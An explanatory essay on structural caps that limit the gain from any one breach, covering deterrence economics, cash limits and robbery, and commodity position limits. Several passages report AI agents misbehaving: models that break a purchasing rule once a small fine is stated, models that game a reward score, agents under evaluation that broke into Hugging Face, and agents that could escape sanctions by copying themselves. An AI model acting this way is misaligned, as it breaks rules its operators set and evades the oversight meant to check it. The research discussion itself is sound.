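# Structural caps that keep any single breach from being decisive

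## Why raising penalties can fail and how limiting the gain helps

A structural cap limits how much any one actor could gain by breaking the rules once, by restricting the positions, powers, permissions or market share that actor can hold. A commodity exchange may cap the number of contracts one trader can hold. Banking law caps what a bank can lend to a single borrower, a constitution limits what one office can do without the consent of another, and a company limits what one employee can pay out on a single signature. A cap is in place before any offence and reduces the reward for committing one, whereas fines and prison terms are imposed afterwards and try to deter through punishment.

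A breach is one act, or one coordinated set of acts, that breaks a rule or agreement for gain. The attainable gain is the most money, power or control an actor could get from one breach. The penalty ceiling is the largest punishment anyone can actually impose, which depends on the offender's wealth, the law, and whether the punisher can still act after the breach. A breach is decisive when its gain is so large or lasting that later punishment cannot outweigh it, or when nobody is left who can carry out the punishment. Decisive breaches are hard for any system of penalties to deter, and the case for structural caps rests largely on the claim that limiting the gain can deter breaches that no available penalty deters.

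### The compliance condition

The economics of deterrence goes back to Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968. It treats an offender as someone who weighs what an offence brings in against the punishment it is likely to cost. A higher chance of capture and a harsher sentence then do the same work, since either one raises the expected cost. For an actor that keeps its gain even if the authorities catch it, the comparison comes down to one inequality, the compliance condition:

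G ≤ p(F + R)

G is the attainable gain, p is the chance that the authorities catch the actor, F is the fine, and R is the value of the future business the actor loses once others know what it did. R is counted separately because much honest dealing depends on it and never involves a court. For example, a supplier who ships bad goods loses the next order whether or not anyone sues.

Suppose the authorities catch half of all breaches, so that p = 0.5. A firm that is caught loses $9 million of future business, and a court can collect at most its entire wealth of $20 million. The expected cost of a breach is then at most 0.5 × (20 + 9), or $14.5 million, so a breach worth $50 million is profitable. Deterring it by fines alone would take a fine of $91 million. A legislature could enact that fine, but the firm could not pay more than $20 million of it. Even if the authorities caught every offender,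 the breach would cost the firm only $29 million, which is still less than the $50 million gain.

Suppose the firm's position is now capped so that no breach can bring in more than $10 million. The fine, the police and the firm's reputation are unchanged, but the firm does better to comply, since 10 is less than 14.5. The cap would still deter breaches if the detection rate fell from one half to about 35%, or if it stayed at one half and the firm had no future business to lose. In this example, any cap up to $14.5 million deters breaches. A cap far below that restricts honest business and adds only a margin for error.

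Assuming that the firm keeps its gain even when punished makes penalties look weaker than they sometimes are. The assumption fits cases where a secret has already been sold, the money spent, a rival bankrupted or an office seized. Where the authorities can take the gain back, the firm profits only when it escapes punishment, and the condition becomes (1 − p)G ≤ p(F + R). With the same numbers, the largest gain that penalties can deter doubles to $29 million, so the $50 million breach is still profitable. G is also the gain to whoever makes the decision, so requiring several people to approve a payment can lower G without reducing the payment, because conspirators have to share it.

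### Where the penalty ceiling comes from

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) is the standard treatment of how wealth limits punishment. It deals with people and firms that cause accidents they cannot pay for. Someone with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 the same as one of $30,000. A utility with $100 million in assets may therefore build a nuclear plant that could do billions in damage. In Shavell's model, when injurers must pay for all the harm they cause, those with few enough assets take no care, and above that level care rises with assets. A negligence rule reduces the problem because an injurer who takes proper care owes nothing. Injurers therefore find proper care worthwhile even when their assets are somewhat less than the harm they might do. The model covers careless accidents rather than deliberate breaches for gain, but the same limit applies to breaches, since raising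 a fine above what the rule-breaker can pay adds no deterrence.

Most of Shavell's remedies try to raise the ceiling on penalties. The state can require liability insurance, demand a minimum level of assets, extend liability to an employer or parent company, or threaten prison, and he finds drawbacks in nearly all of them. Compulsory insurance works if the insurer can observe how careful its client is, but otherwise a fully insured client has no reason to be careful. A minimum-assets rule could shut out a chemical firm that can pay for the $100,000 of harm it should expect to cause, because it lacks the $2 million that a rare accident might cost. Shavell also lists direct safety regulation, which is the closest of these remedies to a structural cap because it changes what the injurer may do but not what he would owe. How well it works depends on what the regulator knows.

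Offenders can also influence how much they can be made to pay. *Optimal Structure of Penalties with Judgment-Proof Injurers* (Pommey, 2026) cites evidence that large firms prefer to buy inputs from small firms with few assets when those inputs are risky to make, which protects the large firms' own money if there is an accident. In its model, a principal hires an agent to prevent accidents. If the principal must ensure that the agent can pay, the way a regulator divides the fine between them has no effect, because their private contract undoes the division. If the agent might be insolvent, putting more of the fine on the agent reduces prevention, so a regulator that wants as few accidents as possible should put the whole fine on the principal.

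The ceiling may be even lower for software. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) points out that an AI agent under sanction could copy itself and obtain new credentials, much as the owners of an indebted company close it and open another. That would eliminate R as well as F, since the agent would not mind losing a reputation attached to credentials it had discarded. The paper proposes requiring AI agents to hold registered capital or insurance against the damage they might do, modeled on the Roman *peculium*, a fund whose value set the limit of an owner's liability. This would raise the ceiling only to the size of the deposit or policy.

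### Penalties below the ceiling

The argument so far assumes that the actor calculates correctly. Experiments that give language models the same choice many times suggest that a penalty can also fail well below the ceiling. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had twelve models act as a company purchasing assistant, with a rule that purchases over $1,000 must go to environmentally certified vendors. The cheapest certified vendor charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800. When the prompt stated the rule as a command and mentioned no penalty, Google's Gemini 3 Flash complied every time. When the prompt added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400, compliance fell to 34%. With a likely audit and a $7,200 fine, compliance returned to 100%.

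A breach saved $2,400, so it was still profitable on average when it carried only a small chance of a $2,400 fine, and stating the fine let the model work that out. Okamoto and colleagues compare this with Gneezy and Rustichini's study of day-care centres, where a fine for late collection led more parents to come late because they treated the fine as a price. But the effect is far from universal. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash obeyed the command in every scored trial, with or without the small fine. Each cell has at most 25 trials, so a gap of a few points means little, but a fall from 100 to 34 is well outside the noise.

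The compliance condition is the same under a 2% chance of a fine of 50 as under a 20% chance of a fine of 5. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested this equivalence on small language models trained with rewards from an imperfect scoring model that they could learn to game. A random share of answers was checked against a better measure of quality, and those that gamed the score were fined, with p × F held constant as the audit rate changed. Independent judge models then compared the trained model's answers with answers from before this training. The trained model's win rate was 66.6% with no audits and 67.2% with rare, severe audits, although these halved the share of the apparent improvement that came from gaming. Raising the audit rate from 2% to 20% increased the win rate by about four points. Rare, severe audits did worse partly because a rare and enormous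 fine lets a few samples dominate the training signal. The result shows that p × F can be the wrong summary of a penalty, but I would not rely on it for deterrence in general, because firms do not learn this way.

A cap limits G and leaves p and F unchanged, so the designer does not need to know how the actor perceives p and F. *Mean field games as a tool for AI safety* (2026) makes this point with a model of the July 2026 attack in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In the model, putting the record that tempts the agents out of their reach, which amounts to a cap of zero, prevents the attack at every value of the agents' parameters. Detection prevents it only if the agents believe detection is certain enough, and they would lower their estimate of the risk after watching their peers attack for days without consequence.

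### How a cap on one breach can fail

Suppose a breach by the firm with the $10 million cap has a 90% chance of disabling whoever would punish it. If the firm's customers and partners are as helpless as the court, the expected cost falls to a tenth of what it was, $1.45 million. The capped breach is now profitable, and a breach worth only $2 million would be too. A cap on money would have to be very low to deter the firm. The cap should instead apply to the power to disable the punisher, such as command over the police or the ability to erase the audit log. Capping the size of the breach can also help, because a small breach may be unable to disable the punisher. In that case, the cap lowers the 90% chance as well as the gain.

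The extreme case is the race to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of work. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) considers making developers in that race privately liable for the catastrophes they cause. No legal system would survive an existential catastrophe to collect damages, so liability could reach only the collateral a developer had posted beforehand. In the paper's model, liability still deters developers somewhat, but the paper also proposes sharing the prize among the racers to limit the gain from winning and so reduce the urge to deploy first.

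Suppose the punisher remains intact, but the firm commits two capped breaches before anyone detects either. If the punisher treats them as one offence, the firm stands to gain $20 million at the same expected cost as before, $14.5 million, and the cap fails. Sentencing the firm twice would not help much, because the first fine already takes everything it owns. A separate chance of detection for each breach does help. With two independent chances of one half, the authorities catch the firm three times in four, the expected cost rises to $21.75 million, and the firm complies. But a third breach, even with its own chance of detection, raises the gain to $30 million and the expected cost to only about $25.4 million, so the firm can again expect to profit.

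Stigler (1974) observed in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* that a thief who would lose a hand for taking $5 may as well take $5,000. The thief faces no marginal deterrence, which is the extra punishment that makes a larger crime worse for the criminal than a smaller one. Likewise, an actor that has already reached its penalty ceiling faces no further punishment for taking more. The compliance condition should therefore use the cap on the gain from each breach, multiplied by the number of breaches that fit into the time before detection. Whoever enforces the cap must also add together the accounts, subsidiaries or agents under common control, a step called aggregation. Otherwise, a firm can avoid the cap by opening a second account.

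### Dividing a bargain into small steps

Parties to a deal can set their own cap on the gain from cheating, without an authority to impose it. Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) studies threats and promises, especially between nations, which have no reliable court over them. Promises matter when an agreement leaves someone an incentive to cheat. One way to remove that incentive is to eliminate whatever makes cheating worthwhile. For example, two countries that agree not to make military use of an island may have to destroy its usefulness. This caps the gain from cheating at zero, but it requires a large sacrifice.

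Dividing an agreement into small steps is easier than raising the penalty for breaking it. Schelling observes that many agreements hold only because each side values its future dealings more than what it could grab today, which satisfies the compliance condition without a fine. Parties who have no future dealings can create them by dividing the deal into pieces. In his example, two people each agree to send a million dollars to the Red Cross on condition that the other does. If one pays first, the other is tempted to keep his money. Each foresees this, so neither pays. If they pay in small instalments instead, each can test the other's good faith without risking more than one instalment. With a hundred instalments of $10,000, a cheat gains at most $10,000 and loses the rest of an arrangement that he wanted.

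Threats can be divided in the same way. A donor's threat to end all foreign aid is hard to believe because carrying it out would hurt both sides. A threat to make a small cut for each small misuse of funds is easier to believe, and if the recipient doubts it, the donor can show that the threat is real with a few cuts that do little damage. The penalty also grows with the offence, unlike the one Stigler's thief faced.

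Schelling warns that the offender can also proceed in small steps. If the act is divisible and retaliation comes only in "the large economy size", he can perform it bit by bit and never commit the dramatic act that would trigger it. A cap on each step does little to stop him if nobody counts the steps. This is the two-breach failure again, but as a deliberate strategy with no obvious stopping point. Schelling would attach modest penalties to the increments, including preparatory ones that do no harm in themselves. For example, a man who would kick a dog should face a small punishment for each step he takes toward it.

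The Red Cross bargain is weakest at the last instalment, when a strictly calculating giver has no later payments to lose and so keeps the money. The other giver foresees this and has no reason to make the payment before it, and the same reasoning rules out every earlier payment. Martin and Schlag (2019), in *Split it up to Create Incentives*, prove that splitting works if the players ignore very small gains, meaning that a player departs from the plan only when that would bring more than some threshold ε. They suggest that people might behave like this because working out a deviation takes effort, breaking an agreed plan is embarrassing, and the other side may have some minor means of retaliation.

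Their construction works backwards from the last contribution, which is small enough that the player who owes it will not bother to withhold it. The prospect of receiving it makes a somewhat larger contribution worth making in the round before, and so on back to the first round. Contributions therefore begin large and typically shrink. In one example, a seller provides effort, a buyer pays for it, and both sides have to reach a set total. With ε at 1% of the potential surplus, this takes 18 rounds, compared with 50 if every round is the same size. With ε at 5%, it takes seven rounds, compared with ten.

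Sometimes a very short sequence of steps is enough. In one example, a ferryman carries a passenger across the river, collects the whole fee at the dock, and only then lets the passenger off. Letting the passenger off is almost no burden to the ferryman but matters a great deal to the passenger.

The result depends entirely on the threshold ε. At ε = 0 the unravelling returns, and when payoffs vary smoothly with contributions, the number of rounds needed grows without limit as ε approaches zero. Impatience also raises this number, from 18 to 50 if players value each later round at 90% of the one before. How far one can rely on ε in practice is uncertain. The assumption seems to suit two people who will meet again socially better than an actor that can compare its options with little effort and faces no social embarrassment.

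The shrinking schedule is useful even to someone who doubts the threshold. The amount an actor can safely be trusted with depends on how much future benefit it still has to lose, which falls as a relationship nears its end. In the running example, a $14 million cap deters a breach while the firm has $9 million of future business at stake, but fails once that drops below $8 million. The $10 million cap deters until the firm's last day. A uniform cap has to be low enough for an employee who is about to leave, or else the employer has to lower it when he gives notice.

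### Deterring a breach and limiting its damage

The argument so far assumes an actor that compares G with its expected cost. A cap also has an effect that doesn't depend on this assumption. If the firm in the example is reckless or misinformed and goes ahead anyway, it takes $10 million instead of $50 million. Schelling notes that threats often cannot control madmen or small children, but a limit on what they can reach works on both. Polinsky and Shavell's survey of public law enforcement likewise lists incapacitation, which stops an offender from offending whatever he thinks of the penalty, separately from marginal deterrence. Prison incapacitates people after a conviction, whereas a cap's main drawback is that it partly incapacitates everyone in advance, including honest people.

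The difference matters most where it is doubtful that the offender takes punishment into account. *Deviant Machines* (2026), a criminological study of misconduct by AI agents, concludes that classical deterrence does not apply to the cases it examines, because deterrence requires an offender who anticipates a sanction. Some agents that recognized the norm went ahead anyway, while others declined. The study also raises the possibility that a penalty during training, if it is the only available sanction, will teach evasion unless developers keep the behaviour they penalize separate from the signals they monitor.

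*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) instead assumes a fully calculating AI agent, which divides a fixed capacity between useful services and an unauthorised task. The agent weighs the business income it expects to lose by diverting one more unit of capacity against the gain in the score it is pursuing. In the basic model, the firm's owner cannot enforce how the agent uses its capacity but can choose how much to delegate. That choice limits the diversion whether or not the agent calculates, so a cap helps somewhat even when a designer cannot tell which kind of agent it has.

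Limiting the gain may help less than hoped, because the harm from a breach can be much larger than what the offender gains. A robber who takes $50 from a till may also injure the clerk, and a saboteur may want nothing for himself. In such cases, a cap can deter offenders who weigh gains against risks but do very little to contain the others.

Total losses can fall because there are fewer breaches (deterrence) or because the same number of breaches each cause a smaller loss (damage limitation), so the total alone doesn't show which effect occurred. A shop that keeps less cash in the till will lose less in each robbery. Finding out whether robbers also come less often, or have only moved to the shop next door, requires counting the robberies at both shops.

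## Cash limits and robbery

Cash limits on buses and in betting shops and convenience stores are the simplest test of a structural cap. The owner reduces the cash a robber can take, G in the compliance condition, while the law against robbery and the sentence for it stay the same. Robberies are also frequent enough for researchers to compare totals before and after the change.

### More police or less cash

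New York City tried both remedies within five years. Subway crime was rising fast in early 1965. That April, a few weeks after the murder of a 17-year-old on a train, Mayor Robert Wagner ordered police onto every train and into every station between 8 p.m. and 4 a.m. The transit police grew from 1,219 officers to more than 3,100. Chaiken, Lawless and Stevenson (1974), in *The Impact of Police Activity on Crime*, found that night-time felonies fell to as little as a third of their previous level. Reported crime can fall because police record less of it, so the researchers also counted robberies of the transit authority itself, nearly all of them at token booths. Clerks almost always report these because they have to account for the missing money. At night, these robberies dropped from 23 in the first quarter of 1965 to three in the second.

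The patrols cost at least $13 million a year, or about $35,000 for each felony deterred, while the average booth robber took about $150. Some of those felonies were much worse than theft, so the city may still have thought the patrols worth the money. Daytime robberies of the authority also fell temporarily, from 22 to two, although daytime patrols were no heavier than before. Chaiken and colleagues attribute this drop to robbers' confusion about the new schedule, and the effect wore off in about eight months. By 1970 the hourly rate of felonies was about 6.5 times as high during the day as at night.

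In August 1969 New York's buses introduced exact fares. Drivers stopped giving change, and passengers dropped their money into a locked box. Robberies of bus drivers had risen from almost none in early 1968 to 67 a month just before the change, and afterwards they never exceeded seven a month. The Stanford Research Institute looked at 15 cities that adopted exact fares and found that monthly bus robberies were 98% lower on average afterwards. New York's sudden crime wave might have subsided without any help, and cities tend to act when a problem is at its worst, but it is hard to believe that so many waves ended by chance just when exact fares began.

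### When the driver stops guarding the cash

Santiago, the capital of Chile, took cash off its buses in two stages, finishing in 2007. The first stage suggests that a robber's expected gain depends on more than the money in the box. Until October 2005, drivers earned a share of the fares and bore the loss if someone stole them. They kept the money in an open box beside the wheel, drove about 60 kilometres before they could settle accounts in a safe place, and often carried a stick. A reform called Transantiago then brought in new bus companies that had to pay fixed salaries, but the new fare cards were delayed, so passengers kept paying cash for another 16 months. During that time, robbers could take as much as before, but drivers had less reason to resist.

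Cash robberies on buses rose from 11.4 a week before the reform to 28.2 a week in those months, according to police records that Domínguez (2020) analysed in *How Potential Offenders and Victims Interact*. On 10 February 2007 a contactless card replaced cash on every bus, and robberies averaged 3.8 a week from then until the end of 2010.

Other things changed at the same time. The Metro nearly doubled in length during the first stage, and the companies were gradually bringing in new buses. The second stage introduced new routes, cheap transfers and a smaller fleet on the same day as the card. To separate the effect of cash from these changes, Domínguez compares cash robberies with robberies of phones and other goods on the same buses, since new routes or emptier buses should have affected both. The non-cash robberies rose only from 12.4 to 14.7 a week, then fell to 14.0. Another comparison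 adjusts for changes in the mix of cash and non-cash robberies on the city's streets. Depending on the method, the citywide estimates are that cash robberies rose by 130% to 152% in the first stage and were 42% to 80% below their pre-reform level after the second.

The explanation for the first stage is less certain than the one for the second. Only five of the 15 new companies switched to fixed pay immediately, so such a large rise would be surprising if pay were the only cause. Drivers on fixed pay could also have kept the fares and falsely reported a robbery. Domínguez finds that the rise was spread fairly evenly across hours of the day and days of the week, and takes this as evidence against fraud, but a driver can invent a robbery at any hour. The share of cash robberies involving a gun fell by eight or nine percentage points, and fewer victims reported injuries. Both changes are consistent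 with robbers expecting less resistance, though false reports could also explain the drop in injuries.

This uncertainty affects the estimate of how much the card reduced robberies. If the 28.2 robberies a week were all real, removing the cash cut them by 87%, since drivers stayed on fixed pay. If many were invented, the earlier figure of 11.4 is the safer baseline, because drivers who bore the loss had nothing to gain from faking a robbery. The fall is then 67%, still very large. Dominguez Rivera's *Victim Incentives and Criminal Activity* (2022), the journal version of the study, reports the effect of drivers' resistance and the large decline after cash was removed.

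Domínguez calculates that a city would need 160% to 300% more police presence to achieve a similar reduction. The range is rough because the upper figure relies on an estimate for car theft. It is at least consistent with New York's experience, where the transit force grew by about 150%, with most of the extra officers on duty at night, and night-time felonies fell by up to two-thirds.

### Limits above zero

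A betting shop that takes cash bets needs cash to pay its winners, so it can't go without cash as a bus driver can. In the Australian state of Victoria, a public agency that ran about 430 betting outlets restricted their cash in three steps. In late 1980 it gave staff a cash box with a time lock, which nobody could open on a robber's demand. In late 1981 it limited the drawer at each selling position to A$500, and in late 1987 it put time locks on the main safes. Notices at the entrances advertised the measures. The agency later adjusted the drawer limit to each shop's cash flow, weighing what the business needed against what might tempt a robber. A typical shop had four or five selling positions, so a robber who emptied every drawer could still take A$2,000 or more.

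*Cash Reduction and Robbery Prevention in Australian Betting Shops* (Clarke and McGrath, 1990) compares armed robberies of betting shops with those of banks and of commercial premises generally. The last column shows the average amount stolen from a betting shop as a percentage of the 1979 average, because the agency kept the dollar amounts secret.

| Year | Betting shops | Banks | All commercial premises (firearm robberies only) | Average theft from a betting shop (1979 = 100) |
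|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1979 | 40 | 35 | 303 | 100 |
| 1980 | 47 | 44 | 343 | 45 |
| 1981 | 20 | 40 | 273 | 25 |
| 1982 | 16 | 60 | 304 | 28 |
| 1983 | 11 | 104 | 400 | 23 |
| 1984 | 14 | 96 | 295 | 93 |
| 1985 | 16 | 86 | 324 | 39 |
| 1986 | 10 | 81 | 400 | 18 |
| 1987 | 28 | 129 | 437 | 119 |
| 1988 | 14 | 61 | 262 | 91 |

Between 1980 and 1983, robberies of betting shops fell by 77% while bank robberies more than doubled. The number of shops barely changed, so closures cannot explain the fall. This is good evidence that the first two measures worked, although the timing does not fully fit. Commercial robberies as a whole dropped by a fifth in 1981, so a general lull probably accounted for part of the shops' improvement that year. The average theft more than halved in 1980, although the cash boxes arrived only near the end of that year, and robberies still rose. With so few robberies, one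 or two large hauls can change the average considerably, which may fully explain the change in 1984.

Robberies returned to 28 in 1987, and the average theft was above the 1979 level, which suggests that some robbers were getting past the boxes and drawers. But robberies of banks and other premises also peaked that year. There is little reason to credit the time locks on the main safes for the improvement in 1988, because bank robberies fell by about as much. In the first half of 1989, shortly before the study ended, robbers held up only one betting shop and took A$5.

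*Effectiveness of Crime Prevention Through Environmental Design (CPTED) in Reducing Robberies* (Casteel and Peek-Asa, 2000), a review of robbery prevention, points out that the Victorian study used no statistical controls. It summarizes the study's result as a 38% fall for the shops against 19% for the banks. These figures compare 1988 with the average for 1979 to 1987. The "before" period therefore includes seven years in which the cash boxes were already in use, so the comparison can describe only the effect of the safes.

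Clarke and McGrath also estimate that the cash boxes, which cost A$360,000 to install, had saved about A$250,000 net by the end of 1986. They assume that without the boxes, robberies of betting shops would have followed the trend at other premises, and each robber would have taken as much as robbers did in 1979 and 1980.

### The hundred-dollar threshold

To find out how low a cash limit has to be to deter robbers, researchers for the Southland Corporation, which ran the 7-Eleven chain, asked 241 prisoners in five American states for the smallest amount they would rob a store for. Clarke and McGrath report that most robbers were unwilling to take the risk for less than $100. But in the original paper, which Gainesville's police chief, Wayland Clifton, reprinted in *Convenience Store Robberies in Gainesville, Florida*, about half the prisoners said they would rob for $100, and that share fell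 by more than half between $100 and $50. They expected to find $120 in a convenience store. The prisoners were answering a hypothetical question and had nothing at stake, so their answers are only a rough guide to what robbers do.

Southland reported that its robberies fell fastest between 1978 and 1981, as the average loss came down to around $100. Its earlier experiment does not support reduced cash as the explanation. In 1975, 60 stores in southern California adopted a prevention programme that included cash control, better lighting, clearer windows and staff training, while 60 similar stores did not. Casteel and Peek-Asa report that robberies were 17.5% lower in the first group, or 30% lower after adjusting for differences between the groups, but that the average loss per robbery was the same in both. The programme therefore seems to have deterred robbers without reducing the amount they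 took per robbery. Signs about low cash may have led robbers to expect less money, or the lighting and windows may have mattered more.

Evidence from Florida is also discouraging. In a 1988 conference paper that Clarke and McGrath summarize, Ronald Hunter found that stores with signs announcing a safe and limited cash were no less likely to be robbed than stores without them. A survey of 40 Gainesville stores in Clifton's report likewise found no significant link between such signs and robberies in 1986, though only nine of the stores had a sign. Both comparisons could miss a real effect, because the stores robbed most often have the most reason to put up a sign.

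From July 1986, Gainesville required convenience stores to keep no more than $50 within reach of staff and to say so in the window. The same ordinance required a drop safe or time-release safe, better lighting, cameras and training. Robberies then ran 130% higher than before, although the prisoners' answers had suggested they would fall sharply. The city had promised to drop its plan for a second night-time clerk if robberies halved within 240 days, which meant 16 or fewer, but the stores had more than that in under two months. How many stores obeyed the $50 limit is unknown, so the failure may be due to poor enforcement rather than the limit itself.

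The second clerk became compulsory in April 1987. By late October the city had recorded 20 robberies that year, against 55 in the same period of 1986. Clifton, who had campaigned for the rule, credits the extra clerk. But 1986 was exceptional, with 72 robberies in total, while each of the previous four years had between 20 and 33. At about two robberies a month, 1987 was close to normal. It is less clear than it first appears that the $50 limit failed or that the second clerk reduced robberies.

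### Where the robbers went

If robbers merely move to another target, the capped business gains at its neighbours' expense. This seemed to be happening in New York. Subway robberies were growing by 46% a year before buses began requiring exact fares, and by 92% afterwards. A transit patrolman told *The New York Times* that the men who used to hold up buses and taxis were now robbing change booths.

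Chaiken and colleagues fitted a trend to subway robberies in the quarters before and after the wave of bus robberies, and found growth of about 56% a year. Subway robberies dipped below this trend while bus robberies were common and returned to it once there was no cash to steal on the buses. Some subway robbers had apparently switched to buses and then back. The total for buses and subways together was above the trend during the wave, so the buses had also attracted people who would not otherwise have been robbing the subway. The later rise in subway robberies made up for only a fraction of the fall in bus robberies. These findings depend on a steady exponential trend that the researchers could not explain, and on the subway being the right place to look for displaced robbers, since any who moved to liquor stores would not appear in the figures.

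Displacement also complicates the Victorian comparison, because robbers who gave up on betting shops may have turned to banks. That would have increased bank robberies and made the shops look more successful by comparison. But displacement cannot explain the whole difference. Betting shops had 36 fewer robberies in 1983 than in 1980, while banks had 60 more, so even if all 36 had moved to banks, bank robberies would still have risen by 24. In a separate study, Clarke found no sign of displacement between banks and other premises in Victoria, but robbers in Australian interviews said they would look for easier premises.

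After the card arrived in Santiago, weekly cash robberies fell by about 24 on buses and from 141 to 125 in the streets. Robbers therefore seem unlikely to have replaced each bus robbery with a street robbery, though Domínguez says he cannot rule out some spillover between types of crime.

Even partial displacement matters to whoever decides on the cap. Chaiken and colleagues cite the argument that an administrator responsible for buses, taxis and subways together might never have agreed to exact fares on the buses alone. A bus company has good reason to adopt them, since its drivers are safer and others suffer the displaced robberies.

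### From small thefts to large breaches

None of these places had reached the maximum penalty it could impose. The sentence for robbing a bus driver was already severe relative to the cash in the fare box, and it failed to deter mainly because robbers thought they would get away. New York could make capture more likely by paying for more police, and no robber could disable the courts. The cases therefore support caps as a substitute for expensive enforcement, but they are much weaker evidence about decisive breaches.

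A cap also works differently on many potential offenders than on one. The prisoners' answers imply that each robber has his own threshold, so a limit of $100 deters some and a limit of $50 deters more. An owner who sets the limit a little too high still prevents some robberies. When the potential offender is one large firm, there is only one threshold, and a cap slightly above it may deter nothing.

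The betting agency could also learn from each robbery, at a modest cost, and it tightened its controls three times in seven years. Someone who sets a cap against a breach that may happen once in a generation has no such record to learn from and must choose the level largely by calculation.

The clearest results come from New York and Santiago, where the cap on the cash drivers held was close to zero. That was possible because drivers can carry passengers without holding money. Banks have to lend and traders have to hold positions, so caps on them have to leave something worth taking. They are more like the betting shops and convenience stores, which also needed some cash in the drawer to do honest business, and where the evidence for a partial limit ranges from fairly good to poor.

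## Position limits in commodity markets

A position limit caps how much of a commodity one trader can hold through futures contracts. Doubling a large position can increase a trader's gain many times over, because a large enough position lets him set the price.

### How a corner works

A futures contract is an agreement to buy or sell a fixed quantity of a commodity in a given month and place, at a price agreed now. The buyer is "long" and the seller is "short". A farmer can hedge by selling futures to lock in a price for his crop, while a speculator takes the other side and bears the risk that the price will move. Most traders cancel their contracts before expiry by making the opposite trade, so fewer than 5% end in delivery. A buyer still has the right to insist on delivery, and a seller who lacks the goods must then find them or pay the buyer to release him.

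A corner, or squeeze, exploits a futures buyer's right to demand delivery. Pirrong (1994) explains how in *Squeezes, Corpses, and the Anti-Manipulation Provisions of the Commodity Exchange Act*. The trader demands delivery of more than the deliverable supply, meaning the goods of the right quality that sellers can bring to the delivery point at ordinary cost. Sellers then have to fetch goods from further away, and each extra unit costs them more. If the last unit costs $10 to deliver and the ordinary price is $8, the remaining sellers will pay up to $10 to get out of their contracts, so the trader can make an extra $2 on each contract he sells them. He is also left with more goods than local buyers want and must sell them cheaply, which traders call "burying the corpse".

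The loss on these unwanted goods makes a corner unprofitable for a small holder. The following example uses the linear model in *Cornered* (Pirrong, 2007). Suppose the first bushel of wheat costs about $4 to deliver and each further bushel costs four cents more than the one before. Local buyers will pay about $12 for the first bushel and four cents less for each one after that. In an ordinary month, 100 bushels change hands at $8. Each contract is for one bushel. The table shows what a trader gains if he takes the most profitable number of deliveries.

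| Contracts held | Bushels he takes | Price of the contracts he sells | Price he gets for the bushels | Gain compared with selling everything at $8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 100 | $8 | $8 | $0 |
| 300 | 125 | $9 | $7 | $50 |
| 400 | 150 | $10 | $6 | $200 |
| 600 | 200 | $12 | $4 | $800 |

A corner is not profitable below 200 contracts. Above that, the gain rises with the square of the number of contracts over 200, so a trader with 600 contracts gains 16 times as much as one with 300. A limit of 300 contracts would eliminate most of the attainable gain, and a limit of 200 would eliminate all of it.

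But the safe level changes with the harvest. If a bad year raises the cost of the first bushel to $8, ordinary trade falls to 50 bushels at $10, and a corner becomes profitable above 100 contracts. A trader at the 200-contract limit could then gain $50. Whoever sets the limit therefore has to allow for future shortages.

### The Hunt brothers and silver

Nelson Bunker Hunt and William Herbert Hunt, sons of the Texas oilman H.L. Hunt, had already clashed with regulators over soybeans. In 1977 federal rules limited each speculator, or group acting together, to 3 million bushels, but members of the Hunt family held more than 23 million between them. The ABA Journal reports that the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American futures markets, fined the family $500,000 and asked a court to make them hand over a profit of up to $100 million. Unless the court did so, the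 fine was trivial compared with the profit, even for traders certain they would be caught.

When Congress created the CFTC in 1974, it urged the new agency to regulate silver futures effectively from its first day. *Speculative Position Limits and Metals* (Berkovitz, 2010), a history by the CFTC's then general counsel, recounts that neither the agency nor the exchanges set limits on silver or any other metal at the time. An advisory committee concluded in 1976 that position limits were of little use and that better surveillance should replace them, but the CFTC's own economists disagreed the following year.

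The Hunts had been buying silver since the early 1970s, and in the summer of 1979 they began buying much more. By the end of the year, they and a Bermuda company they partly controlled, International Metals Investment Co. (IMIC), had more than 195 million ounces, according to *The Silver Crisis of 1980* (1982), a staff report by the US Securities and Exchange Commission. That was about 15% of the estimated world stock. The price rose from under $10 an ounce at the start of August to more than $50 on 17 January 1980.

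About half of the position was in futures. A deposit of $30,000 controlled a contract worth more than $170,000, and brokers paid out gains in cash every day. Each $1 rise in the price brought the Hunts and IMIC about $97 million. They also borrowed against their bullion. According to Berkovitz, the Hunts and a second group of traders together owned more than half of the deliverable silver in the New York exchange's depositories. They also held contracts for March delivery equal to 122% of all the silver there. The sellers could have met those contracts in full only by bringing in more silver or buying it from the traders demanding it.

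The exchanges introduced limits after the Hunts had built most of this position. The Chicago Board of Trade set a limit of 600 contracts in October 1979. Comex, the New York exchange, followed on 7 January 1980 with limits of 500 contracts for the nearest months and 2,000 overall. The Hunts and IMIC held about 20,000 contracts on the two exchanges. On 21 January Comex restricted silver trading to reducing existing positions, except for genuine hedging. The next day the price fell by about $10, to $34.

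On 23 January Comex told brokers to add together the accounts of Bunker, Herbert, their brother Lamar, Herbert's son Douglas and IMIC before applying its limits. Aggregation mattered because SEC investigators counted 21 family members and related entities that held or traded silver. The Los Angeles Times' *$10-Million Fine Levied on Nelson Bunker Hunt* (1989) reports that the CFTC later alleged the Hunts also tried to get round the limits by opening accounts in other people's names.

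The new rules were probably not the only cause of the crash. High prices had reduced industrial demand and led people to sell silver jewellery and coins, and banks were becoming reluctant to lend the Hunts more money. The Hunts' silver-related loans still rose from $522 million in mid-January to $1.4 billion in late March, as they paid brokers to cover losses from falling prices and took delivery of more metal. They stopped paying on 25 and 26 March, and the price fell to $10.80 on 27 March.

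The Hunts' losses also threatened their brokers, who had guaranteed the trades. Bache, one of the largest, had only $38 million of capital above its required minimum at the end of February. When it sold most of the Hunts' position a month later, their accounts were $55 million short. The Hunts also owed $434 million on 31 March to Engelhard, a metals company that had sold them silver in January. Volcker (1980), then chairman of the Federal Reserve, described the danger that Engelhard would sue, bankrupt the Hunts and set off a mass sale of silver "to the peril of all creditor institutions". Engelhard instead accepted oil interests in the Canadian Arctic, and a $1.1 billion loan arranged through a family oil company paid off other debts.

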